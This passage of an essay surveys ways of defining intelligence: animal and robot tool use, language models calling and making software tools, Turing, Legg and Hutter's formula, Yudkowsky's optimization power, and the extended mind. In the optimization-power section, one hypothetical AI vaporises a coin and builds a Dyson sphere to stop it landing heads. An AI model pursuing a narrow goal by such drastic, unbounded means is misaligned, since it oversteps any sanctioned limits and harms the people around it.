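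Judging animals by their tools also misses capable animals that make few or none. According to Colbourne and Auersperg, researchers have counted 42 kinds of tool use among wild chimpanzees, 38 among orangutans and 13 among bonobos. But bonobos in zoos and sanctuaries use tools about as varied and complex as those of captive chimpanzees, and experiments that compare the great apes directly find few differences. Wild gorillas hardly ever use tools, perhaps because they can tear open most food by force, but a survey of a dozen zoos found that nearly all their gorillas used them.

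Captivity gives animals time to play with objects and less need to look for food, but it can also make them perform worse. When Köhler's research station closed, six of his chimpanzees went to a zoo in Berlin, where cold, poor food and illness killed them all within three years. One had a son there, Kaspar, who lost his mother and also lost an arm. A psychologist then studied Kaspar to find out how chimpanzees naturally behave when isolated from other chimpanzees. The University of Auckland reports the view that trauma and isolation probably shaped much of the behaviour the psychologist took to be natural.

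Anatomy also affects how animals perform on tool tests. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* argues that the usual tests of animals favour human strengths, such as hand-eye coordination. The kea, a New Zealand parrot, has a beak that can't hold a stick straight. Some keas have learned to use sticks anyway, by fiddling them through an opening, but a kea that fails a stick test may have failed because of its beak rather than a lack of intelligence.

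In January 2026 the journal *Current Biology* published a case of tool use by a cow. Veronika, a 13-year-old pet in an Austrian village, had been picking up sticks to scratch herself for years. Vetmeduni's *Flexible use of a multi-purpose tool by a cow* explains that researchers laid a deck brush on the ground in front of her, with the bristles pointing left or right at random, and recorded which end she used and on which part of her body. She preferred the bristles for her back, which she scratched with broad sweeps, and used the smooth handle end for softer parts such as her udder, where she pushed carefully. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Cow Named Veronika Can Scratch Her Back With a Broom* reports 70 trials and quotes an outside expert on farm animals who found the result very convincing.

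Because the brush was placed at random, Veronika can't have just been using whichever end was nearer. The researchers say that the only other solid evidence of an animal using different parts of one tool for different jobs comes from chimpanzees. But Veronika didn't make the brush, and she could have learned from years of scratching that rough things feel good on her back and bad on her udder. That is still flexible tool use, though it doesn't require her to know why bristles scratch.

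One cow's tool use also doesn't show how many other cows could use tools. Most cows die much younger and have nothing to pick up, so their not using tools is very weak evidence that they couldn't.

### Listening for technology

Astronomers who look for intelligent life elsewhere also have to use technology as a proxy, because nobody knows how to detect intelligence itself at that distance. In 1960 Frank Drake pointed a radio telescope at two nearby stars and listened for artificial signals, and he and his successors have searched mostly for radio transmitters. *The Problem with Intelligence*, an essay from Tim O'Reilly's publishing company, goes further and proposes that the only useful definition of intelligent life would be based on signals detectable from off the planet.

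By that definition, there was no intelligent life on Earth when Newton was alive. An ocean species with no way to make fire or smelt metal might never qualify, however clever it was. The proxy can also produce false alarms. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a graduate student at Cambridge, detected extremely regular radio pulses from a source in the sky. Her group half-jokingly labelled it LGM, for "little green men", before realizing it was a spinning star.

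It still makes sense to listen for signals, because an artificial one would be strong evidence of intelligence somewhere in its history, even though silence is only weak evidence of its absence. Drake separated intelligence from technology in his equation for estimating the number of detectable civilisations. One term is the share of inhabited planets where intelligence develops, and another is the share of those where it leads to signals we could pick up.

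### The MacGyver Test

The hardest thing to establish about Betty was what she could already do. Designers can sometimes list everything a robot can already do, and Sarathy and Scheutz (2017) based a definition on this in *The MacGyver Test*. They named their test after the hero of a 1980s television series who escapes danger by improvising with paper clips and rubber bands.

Sarathy and Scheutz start from classical planning, a branch of AI in which a problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are true afterwards. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. They distinguish the agent's "world", which covers everything its sensors and limbs would allow it to perceive and do, from its "subdomain", the part of that world it currently knows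 about. In a MacGyver problem, the agent could reach the goal in its world but not within its subdomain, so the problem is solvable, but not by ordinary planning with what the agent already knows.

In the main example, a robot has to fasten two wooden blocks together with a screw that is already loosely in place. Its toolbox normally holds a screwdriver, pliers and a hammer, and a towel, a coin, a mug and some duct tape are nearby. The robot would normally select the screwdriver, engage it with the screw and turn it, but the screwdriver is missing. The robot can select only a tool that is available and designed for the fastener in question. Without one, it can't engage the screw, so it can't tighten it and fasten the blocks.

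To continue, the robot has to change its description of the problem. Its rule for engaging a screw has a slot that only tools can fill. If it lets other objects fill the slot, it can try the coin, whose edge fits the groove in the screw. The mug and the towel probably won't work, but the robot may have to try them to find out. Once it adds the new action to its knowledge base, tightening the screw is an ordinary planning problem again.

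Now suppose the screw sits at the bottom of a narrow hole. The coin still fits the groove but can't reach it. The robot knows how to grab fasteners with pliers, so it can relax that rule as well and grab the coin. The pliers and coin, perhaps held together with duct tape, form a long screwdriver, so the robot has now made a tool instead of just using a found object.

Sarathy and Scheutz prove that a computer could always determine whether a task is a MacGyver problem, because the number of possible states is finite. But the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, which makes this infeasible in practice. A robot with no screwdriver has no quick way to tell a MacGyver problem from an impossible one, and so to decide whether it should keep trying.

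"The MacGyver Test" proposes measuring a problem's difficulty by the length of the shortest computer program that could list the best solutions. This measure is mathematically precise, but no general method can calculate it, and someone would have to know the best solutions first. To track progress during a test, the paper proposes a judge who watches the agent and estimates how likely it is to succeed. It doesn't specify how to score resourcefulness, so it is a guide to writing tests rather than a finished test.

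The recipe is still good because it requires the tester to state what the subject knew beforehand. If Betty already had a routine for bending things into shape, her problem may never have been a MacGyver problem. Its weakness is that a robot could solve the screw problem by pressing every object in the room against the screw until one turned it. Sarathy and Scheutz want testers to watch how an agent solves a problem, which should expose such trial and error, but their formal definition of an insightful solution doesn't exclude it.

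### Robots that build tools

Nair, Balloch and Chernova (2019), in *Tool Macgyvering*, had a robot arm build simple tools out of parts, which they believed was a first for a physical robot. They distinguished three levels of improvisation. A person without a screwdriver could turn the screw with a knife, or with a coin held in a clothespin, which replaces the object but keeps the action. The person could also hammer the screw in, which changes the action too, or tie the boards together with rope instead, which achieves the goal by a different effect. The robot worked only at the easiest level, replacing the object.

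For each task, the robot received four loose parts, some with magnets, and a 3D model of an ordinary hammer, spoon or spatula. It ranked the possible combinations by how closely their shapes, sizes and proportions matched the model, then built the most promising one and tried it. It needed two attempts for the hammer, one for the spoon and two for the spatula when it knew where the magnets were, but 6, 14 and 17 when it had to find them by trial and error.

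The first hammer looked the most like a hammer, but it broke when the robot hit a box with it. The next one looked less like a hammer but held together because a curved part supported the joint. The second was the better tool, but the program had only moved to the next item on its list and hadn't worked out why the first one failed. Sultan, by contrast, inspected the end of a blocked tube before trying to join it.

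*Tool Macgyvering* (Nair, Shrivatsav and Chernova, 2020) describes a later version with a wider choice of objects. It received an action, such as "hit", "scoop" or "screw", and ten objects from a collection of 58. It assessed shapes with a depth camera and materials with a handheld scanner, partly because earlier versions had proposed hammers made of foam. It also checked whether it could join objects by piercing or gripping one with another. In 58 of 60 cases (97%) it eventually found the combination that people had marked as correct, compared with 60% and 27% for two earlier methods. One of its tools was a screwdriver made from pliers and a coin, as Sarathy and Scheutz had imagined.

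The correct combination ranked about sixth on average among the robot's roughly 100 possibilities, so it would usually have had to build several useless tools first. More importantly, people had done much of the inventing. They had told the robot which action to perform and how to move, decided that each tool should have two parts, and listed which materials suit which jobs. The robot didn't discover for itself that a screw needs something thin and hard to turn it, whereas nobody had told Sultan that he needed a longer stick. The robot's success shows that it had the useful ability to recognise parts for a familiar tool among unfamiliar objects.

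More recent systems also design the shape of the tool. For *VLMgineer* (2025), George Gao and colleagues used a vision-language model, a language model that can also interpret images. The model proposed tools for a given task, along with the movements for using them. A simulator tested these designs, and the model varied and combined the most successful ones over several rounds. On a set of everyday tasks, the resulting tools did better than both ordinary human tools and tools that the model designed to human specifications. People still chose the tasks and the measure of success, but nobody had to supply a picture of the finished tool. This is much closer to Bergson's idea of varying tools without limit, although the model relied on the simulator to identify bad designs.

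### Calling a software tool and inventing one

A language model produces text, so it can't run a software tool by itself. Developers give it a description of each tool, with a name, a sentence on what the tool does and a list of the inputs it needs. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness, which is the software around the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then either answers or makes another request.

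Suppose someone asks what 340 dollars is worth in yen, and one of the model's tools looks up exchange rates. The model writes a request with the tool's name and the two currency codes, then pauses. The harness runs the lookup and returns a rate of, say, 150 yen to the dollar. The model can multiply the numbers itself or send them to a calculator, then answers that the money is worth 51,000 yen. An agent might go through hundreds of these cycles to finish a long task.

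The model has to choose a suitable tool, fill in the inputs correctly and interpret the result. The task doesn't require knowledge of where exchange rates come from or how the lookup program works. Whether the calculator then counts as part of the model's intelligence is a separate question. The best evidence comes from cases where something goes wrong. If the model puts the currencies in the wrong order, the tool will return about 0.0067, and a model that follows a routine will report that 340 dollars is worth 2 yen. A model that detects the absurd result and swaps the currencies has passed something like a trap-tube test.

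Inventing a tool requires recognizing that no available tool will do the job and working out what would. Tianle Cai and colleagues separated making tools from using them in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023). They showed a strong model, GPT-4, a few examples of a type of problem, such as finding a time when several people can meet. It wrote a small program to solve problems of that type and tested it on further examples. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, then only had to pass each new problem to the program in the right form, and did about as well as GPT-4 at much lower cost. Someone who saw only the finished schedules would have no reason to think one model was more capable than the other.

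It is even harder to tell whether a solution is new to a language model than it was with Betty. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text, including plenty of advice on using a coin as a screwdriver and many programs that fetch exchange rates. A tester who takes away a model's exchange-rate tool and leaves it with a web browser may therefore not have set a MacGyver problem. To find out, the tester would have to search the model's training data, and might still miss a very similar solution. Some newer tests, such as ARC-AGI-3, try to avoid this problem by using unfamiliar games with no instructions.

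The control that Rutz and colleagues wanted for Betty would be much easier to run on a model. The tester could include tasks that need no new tool and see whether the model writes a program anyway.

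## Reaching goals with limited resources, since 1950

### Turing and McCarthy

The mathematician Alan Turing made it respectable to ask what a machine can do instead of whether it thinks. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) started with the question "Can machines think?" but soon abandoned it. He wrote that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the word "think", it would have to be found by opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He proposed a game instead. A man and a woman sat in another room and answered an interrogator's typed questions, and the man tried to pass for the woman. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

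In Turing's game, typed answers separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing didn't want to penalise a machine for losing beauty contests, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Johnson's armless man would be at no disadvantage if he could dictate his answers, but a chimpanzee that makes excellent termite probes would fail at the first question. The game judges a system by its performance, but only in conversation, because the interrogator can't ask for physical demonstrations.

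In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. It took about 75 years. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, interrogators talked for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a character. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

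Turing didn't offer the imitation game as a definition. He granted that a machine might do something worth calling thinking that was very different from what people do, and that such a machine could fail the game. For example, a machine would be recognizable if it added large numbers instantly and correctly. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

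John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the Turing test one-sided because passing it is good evidence of intelligence, but an intelligent machine could still fail. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Suppose one removal man gets a piano upstairs by brute strength and another does it by working out the angle at which it clears the banister. Both achieve the goal, but the second relies more on computation.

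McCarthy admitted that nobody could yet say in general which kinds of computation should be called intelligent. He was also unhappy with some machines that achieved their goals, such as chess programs that played at grandmaster level but, in his view, substituted huge amounts of computation for understanding. An earlier researcher had called chess the fruit fly of AI, and McCarthy complained that the field then behaved like geneticists who breed fruit flies for racing. His definition doesn't mention efficiency, but he evidently cared about it, because he thought that if a program needs a vast amount of computation to match a person, its designers don't understand how to do the task.

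Any definition of this kind also needs a way to tell what has goals. *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on an essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), summarises one answer. A system has a goal when its outcomes are a more useful guide to its behaviour than its mechanism is. A resident does best to think of a thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, while the technician who repairs it does better to think about the wiring. So whether a thermostat has a goal depends partly on who is looking at it. This causes little trouble for engineers who set a system's goal themselves, but more for people studying animals such as crows.

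### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later became senior researchers at Google DeepMind, wanted a measure of intelligence that doesn't reward resemblance to people. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) describes a Turing test in which the judges mistook a human for a machine. One judge explained that no human being would know that much about Shakespeare. Legg and Hutter started their measure from a definition in words: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

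To make this exact, they let an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins repeatedly, and the agent wins a dollar each time it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. The reward replaces instructions, so the same agent can face any number of goals without understanding language, much as a trainer can teach a dog with treats.

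Legg and Hutter then had to decide how much patience to reward. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 points and the second has 36, but the second catches up at round 640. Which is better depends on when the game stops. Legg and Hutter avoid setting a deadline by admitting only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. Each environment then determines how much it rewards speed.

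Their measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, which mathematically is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer program could describe and whose rewards stay within the limit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
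- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

In a simplified case with only two environments, whose descriptions are 2 and 5 bits long, the weights are 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one gets a weighted total of 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, or about 0.228. An agent that scores 0.5 and 1.0 gets 0.5/4 + 1.0/32, or about 0.156. The second agent earns 50% more reward before weighting, but its weighted total is lower because most of its reward comes from the complex environment, which has the lower weight.

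Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average if the test contains plenty of them.

An intelligent agent won't always do well, and *Universal Intelligence* gives an example. A man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note each time he says yes. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player says yes without hesitation, and the man shoots him. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter conclude that what matters is choosing the actions most likely to succeed, given what the agent knows. This standard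 is better than judging intelligence by a single piece of finished work, which may be due entirely to luck.

The formula ranks Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, very low, because it earns reward only in chess and chess is complex enough to have a tiny weight. A program that just keeps a table of which actions have earned reward scores higher. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but they suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind us, since much of the human brain specialises in handling human senses. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

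Nobody can build AIXI, and nobody can calculate Υ either, because no general method can calculate K. To show that a 100-bit program is the shortest description of an environment, someone would have to run every shorter program, and some of those never stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify the programs that never stop. One can keep finding shorter programs without ever learning that the latest is the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that estimates can approach the true value in the limit. They tried several artificial agents on a prototype test. Its basic method is to generate short programs at random, treat each as an environment, and average the agent's scores.

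Legg and Hutter don't think this counts against the definition. They compare it with randomness. No set of tests can detect every possible pattern in a sequence of digits, but if we defined "random" as passing some particular set, anyone could construct a regular sequence that passes. They argue that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and then look for better tests of it. This is the opposite of Boring's approach to intelligence. It avoids counting pupils as more intelligent just because their school drilled them on IQ questions, but it works only if the ideal is the right one.

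### Where the weights come from

The obvious objection is to the choice of weights, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose that, on a different reference machine, the first of the two environments above takes 5 bits to describe and the second takes 2. The first agent's score then falls to 0.053, the second's rises to 0.266, and the ranking is reversed. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the problem and say that nobody has found an elegant solution, though they expect the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Hibbard (2008) showed that the reference machine must be restricted in some way for the measure to be unbiased.

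Hibbard also proved a "no free lunch" result for a finite version of the measure. Such results show that no strategy beats any other on average if every possible environment counts equally. For every environment that rewards going left after two lefts, another rewards going right. So one agent can score higher than another only if some environments count for more, and the weights determine which agents count as intelligent.

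*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The objection seems right to me in that an environment's simplicity doesn't determine how much it matters. A patient choosing a surgeon, for example, has no reason to care how simple surgery is to describe. Legg and Hutter would answer that a definition of general intelligence shouldn't be built around particular tasks such as surgery, and that simplicity is the least parochial standard available. But then we can't infer much from a high score about how well an agent will handle the environments we actually have.

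### Optimization power

In October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, proposed a measure based on results instead. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, then calculates the fraction that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. A smaller fraction means more optimization power, which is measured in bits as the number of times the whole set of outcomes must be halved to reach that fraction.

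A panel of ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible settings. If only one setting opens a door, finding it counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. If eight settings open the door, finding any of them counts as 7 bits, because only 1 setting in 128 works and 128 is 2 to the seventh power.

The measure can also provide evidence that someone has been at work. Books placed on shelves at random would be very unlikely to end up well ordered, so a well-ordered bookshelf is good evidence of a librarian. But any result looks improbable if we invent a preference for it afterwards. To guard against this, Yudkowsky attributes goals to a thing only when doing so shortens the description of what it does. There is no reason to say that a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads, because that wouldn't shorten the description "it always lands heads".

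A commenter called Toby offered a counterexample with two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. The first task has only two solutions, all 0s and all 1s, out of 2^10,000,000 possible strings, so solving it counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. Vastly more strings make a nice song, so the second task scores lower. Yet a few lines of code can solve the first task, while most people can't write a nice song.

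Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we see the short program at once and don't notice the effort of inventing it. A searcher who tried random strings, and learned only whether each was right or wrong, would find the song first. But another commenter pointed out that if the tester gave partial credit, the first task would again be much easier than the song. The bits of optimization are the same with or without partial credit, because they measure only how rare a result is. The difficulty of reaching it also depends on how the searcher can look for it.

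Other readers gave cases where the measure seems too low rather than too high. In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, one imagined an AI whose only goal is to keep a coin from landing heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, to power its efforts to make sure the coin is gone. It scores only about 1 bit, because the coin had an even chance of landing tails anyway. Another reader objected that many search spaces have no natural size. For example, a programmer looking for the shortest program that does a job can set the size limit at one gigabyte or ten, and the score for the same job will depend on that choice.

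A sensible fix is to compare the result with what would probably have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, includes this baseline in its general set-up as a "default distribution" over outcomes. If the previous user usually leaves the ten switches in the right position, someone who walks in and finds the door open deserves credit for hardly any of the 10 bits. Fagan compares an active history with a passive one for the same reason.

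### A gift of ten billion dollars

Even a perfect measure of results would not distinguish intelligence from wealth. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* uses the example of Bill Gates giving someone ten billion dollars. The recipient can now achieve far more goals in far more places, but nobody would say that the money has made them more intelligent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined the village idiot learning the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can then do things that Einstein can't, and he does them by knowing what to type rather than through muscles or social status.

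*"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* raises the same objection against Legg and Hutter, using a billion dollars as the example. A reader replied that their formula already deals with it. The formula evaluates the same agent in many environments, and the agent brings only its way of choosing actions to each one. A bank balance is part of the environment, so the agent doesn't carry it from one environment to the next.

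This works for the formula but not for the one-sentence definition, which people quote far more often. It also works better for programs than for people. The essay's author asked about charisma and physical strength, which seem to belong to a person as much as intelligence does, because all three depend on the body. The reader replied that an algorithm can have social skills but can't be physically strong, and agreed that the boundary is less clear for an agent that is itself part of the physical world, which includes everything we might want to test.

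The essay suggests another way to distinguish intelligence from resources such as money. Intelligence helps an agent choose and carry out its plans, whereas money mostly helps it carry them out. I find this more useful than asking what is inside the agent. A billion dollars would let a charity carry out a bad plan on a larger scale, while a cleverer charity might change the plan. The distinction is imperfect, though, because money can also buy advice about which plan to choose.

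Yudkowsky himself proposed dividing an agent's optimization power by the resources it uses, and he called the result "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, and "efficient" is meant to correct for the billionaire's resources. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a summary of his essay on the idea, adds that one could instead divide by the amount of optimization that had already gone into the agent. That would lower the digger wasp's score, because its skill comes largely from millions of years of natural selection.

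### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson thought that dividing by resources made little sense. He suggested describing minds the way economists describe factories, with a production function that gives the output for each combination of inputs. In a bakery with two ovens, for example, a second baker might nearly double the number of loaves, while a tenth would only get in the way. A single figure for loaves per baker would not show this. The function also shows how much output would rise with a little more of one input while the others stay the same.

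Yudkowsky's reply, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, concedes much of this with an example. One mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he suspected that the second was better designed. The difference is larger than he suggested. Hitting a 40-bit target by blind guessing takes about 2^40 attempts, or 1.1 trillion, so if a mind could check one guess per operation, the first would do about as well as chance. Guessing an 80-bit target would take about a trillion times as many attempts, yet the second mind needs only twice the computation, so a ratio that is the same for both minds does not measure intelligence.

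He still had doubts about production functions, which came from a list of what he wanted from a definition:

- It should describe what intelligence does, not what it looks like. He compared the Turing test to defining flight as being indistinguishable from a bird, which is true of birds but no use to anyone designing an aeroplane.
- It should give a quantity, not just a yes or no.
- It shouldn't be tailored to humans. The Wright brothers would have got nowhere with a "Fly-Q" test standardised on pigeons.
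- It should allow comparison between minds that want different things.
- It should let an observer recognise a mind without assuming beforehand what it wants.
- It should give credit for creative shortcuts. In real life nothing stops a player from plucking the opponent's queen off the board.
- Ideally, a practical test could measure it. He gave this one up, because he thought it conflicted with allowing for shortcuts and for different goals.
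- It should give a very high score to something that can build its own Dyson sphere, and a low one to something that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

A century after Bergson, the last item makes toolmaking the standard that any definition has to match. Yudkowsky thought production functions would be hard to apply to minds whose goals are unknown or different. A bakery's output is loaves, but an observer of an unfamiliar mind doesn't know what to count. Much of what minds use and produce is also hard to add up. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and somebody who draws on a thousand memories to write an essay hasn't used a thousand units of anything. Market prices would put everything on one scale, but their accuracy depends on the judgment of the people who set them.

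He was eventually willing to accept a ranking without numbers. Natural selection took 3.85 billion years to produce living things, and he was sure that human engineers with that much time and that many trials would do far better, so he ranked humans above natural selection. This kind of comparison works only when one side does better at every level of resources. If one chess player is stronger with five minutes on the clock and another with five hours, there may be no answer to which is more intelligent, and Hanson's function shows why.

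Legg and Hutter reject including resources in the definition of intelligence. If limits on computation are unavoidable, they argue, the definition doesn't need to mention them, and if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

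The rat example shows only that brain size doesn't count. Most people would say that someone who solves a puzzle in a minute has shown more intelligence than someone who takes a week, and that a student who needs one explanation is quicker than one who needs ten. Time and experience therefore matter to how we use the word. Legg and Hutter allow for experience, because an agent that learns faster collects more reward in their environments. François Chollet later based a rival definition on this kind of efficiency.

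### Keeping options open

Two physical proposals try to do without a list of goals. The first appeared in 2013, when Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer published *Causal Entropic Forces* in the journal *Physical Review Letters*. Their equation is:

F = T × ∇S(X, τ)

Here X is the present state of a system, and S measures the variety of paths it could follow over the next stretch of time, τ (tau). ∇ gives the direction in which S increases fastest, T is a constant that sets the strength of the effect, and F is the resulting force. If one state leads to eight equally likely futures (3 bits of entropy) and a neighbouring state leads to two (1 bit), the force pushes the system towards the first.

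Wissner-Gross and Freer applied this force to simple simulated objects. A particle in a box moved to the middle, where it had the most room. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it, since an upright pole can easily fall into many other positions. In the simulation of tool use, a large disc stood for an animal and a small one for food, which was stuck in a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter. The large disc knocked another small disc into the tube and dislodged the food, which it could then push around. It did this because freeing the food disc opened up more possible futures, not because anyone had programmed it to get food.

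The disc's movement looks remarkably like the chimpanzee Sultan's use of sticks, but the program produced it by applying the force to the disc. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in *The New Yorker* that real inanimate objects don't behave this way. For example, the pole on a real cart falls. The physicist Hilbert Kappen also found a mathematical problem. If random noise is equally strong everywhere and time moves in discrete steps, the paths from every starting state have the same entropy, so entropy doesn't increase in any direction and the force is zero.

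Even where the force exists, a program needs an accurate model of the world to calculate it, and must work out a great many possible futures before each move. A disc that was given the model and these calculations had most of the difficult work already done for it.

As an account of intelligence, the equation also wrongly penalizes commitment. A carpenter who saws a board to make a chair rules out most of the things the board could have become. Choosing a longer τ would count the new options the chair creates, but if we can pick τ after seeing what the carpenter did, the theory can explain nearly anything.

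The second proposal, which appeared on LessWrong in March 2026, defines intelligence as "adaptive control of energy through information". In the longer version, an intelligent system uses information and feedback to gather, store and direct energy and other resources towards its goals. It also maintains itself or its goals, and preserves or expands its future options as conditions change. Fire controls nothing, a thermostat adjusts one thing, and a plant shifts its growth between roots and shoots depending on what it needs. A beaver spends energy on a dam that will make food easier to reach later.

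Because this definition includes goals, it can allow the carpenter to saw the board. It also explains why we think poorly of a trader who makes money for years by taking a hidden risk that will eventually ruin him. But unlike Wissner-Gross and Freer's definition, it has no equation, and goals and options can conflict. A mother who spends all her savings on an operation for her child has reached her goal and has few options left. The definition doesn't specify how to weigh options against goals, so anyone scoring her would have to decide that themselves.

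### Does a better tool make its user more intelligent?

MYCIN, a 1974 program, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and recommended treatments. According to McCarthy, it did better than medical students and practising doctors within its limits. Its vocabulary included bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, doctors, hospitals or death. It was useful because its users knew about those things. A hospital that measured only correct prescriptions would have found that doctors did better with MYCIN. That measure would not have shown whether the doctors had become more intelligent, the program was intelligent, or neither.

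In the terms of the 2026 essay on energy, the doctors' intrinsic intelligence stayed the same while their effective intelligence went up. A person alone on a desert island has the same intrinsic intelligence as in a city but much less effective intelligence. The essay also defines a third quantity, autonomy, as how much a system can do to keep itself running without outside help. A large language model may have plenty of intrinsic and effective intelligence, but it depends on people to pay for its electricity.

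Some philosophers think that some tools are part of the person who uses them. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that when something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it.

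They also cite research on the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in one's head, but only about 0.3 seconds with a button, including the time to choose the button. So good players use the button to find out whether a shape fits, instead of doing all the rotation in their heads.

Clark and Chalmers set conditions for counting an object as part of someone's mind, and Otto's notebook meets them. He always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts it automatically, and he wrote the information there himself because he believed it. A library book would fail most of these conditions. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied that a close connection with a thinking process doesn't make a thing part of that process. Even if Otto's notebook is part of his memory, a thicker notebook wouldn't necessarily make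 him cleverer. Clark and Chalmers's argument concerns what counts as part of the mind, and it leaves open how to measure the mind's abilities.

Excluding tools entirely would be odd too. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, object that this leaves out "Fragile Geniuses", such as a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or dress himself. They think most of us are like this, because we would struggle to find food or build a shelter without our technology and the knowledge other people have stored up for us. Some of this support saves us from having to think, but it also lets people specialise and learn harder things, such as quantum mechanics, which no Stone Age person could have learned.

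The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor avoid the problem in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by arguing that the effects of AI should be judged in terms of power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, they would already seem superintelligent to people who lived before technology. On this view, AI may increase human power as earlier tools did, if people stay in control of it.

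"Effective intelligence" increases when a person has more money, so "power" is a better name for it. "Power" also describes much of what people measure when they apply the goal-based definition to finished systems, with their budgets and software included. But the question about intelligence remains, because somebody still has to decide whom to trust with the tools.

Suppose that the carpenter cuts 20 boards an hour by hand and the apprentice cuts 5, and that each cuts 100 with the jig. The carpenter's greater skill adds 15 boards an hour without the jig and nothing with it. The jig adds 80 boards an hour for the carpenter and 95 for the apprentice. No fixed share of the output belongs to the worker, because, as Hanson said of production functions, the value of one input depends on the others. An employer who only wants boards can ignore the difference in skill until a customer asks for an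 angle that the jig doesn't cut.

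## Critics who put judgment and understanding first, 1958 to 1980

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how to measure success at reaching goals, but both took the goals as given. Other writers had objected to taking goals as given decades earlier, the best known being Hannah Arendt, Lewis Mumford, Joseph Weizenbaum and John Searle. Their objections differed, and Arendt and Weizenbaum were willing to call machines intelligent.

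### Arendt on brain power

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt divides human activity into labour, work and action. Labour keeps people alive, and they use up its products, such as bread, almost at once. Work makes things that last, such as tables and houses. Action means starting something new among other people, nearly always with words, as when someone founds a political party. Arendt points out that people can live without labouring by forcing others to do it, and can enjoy the world without adding anything useful to it. She says a slaveholder's life may be unjust but is still human, whereas a life without speech and action is not. For Arendt, then, making things, which Bergson put at the root of intelligence, isn't what makes a life human.

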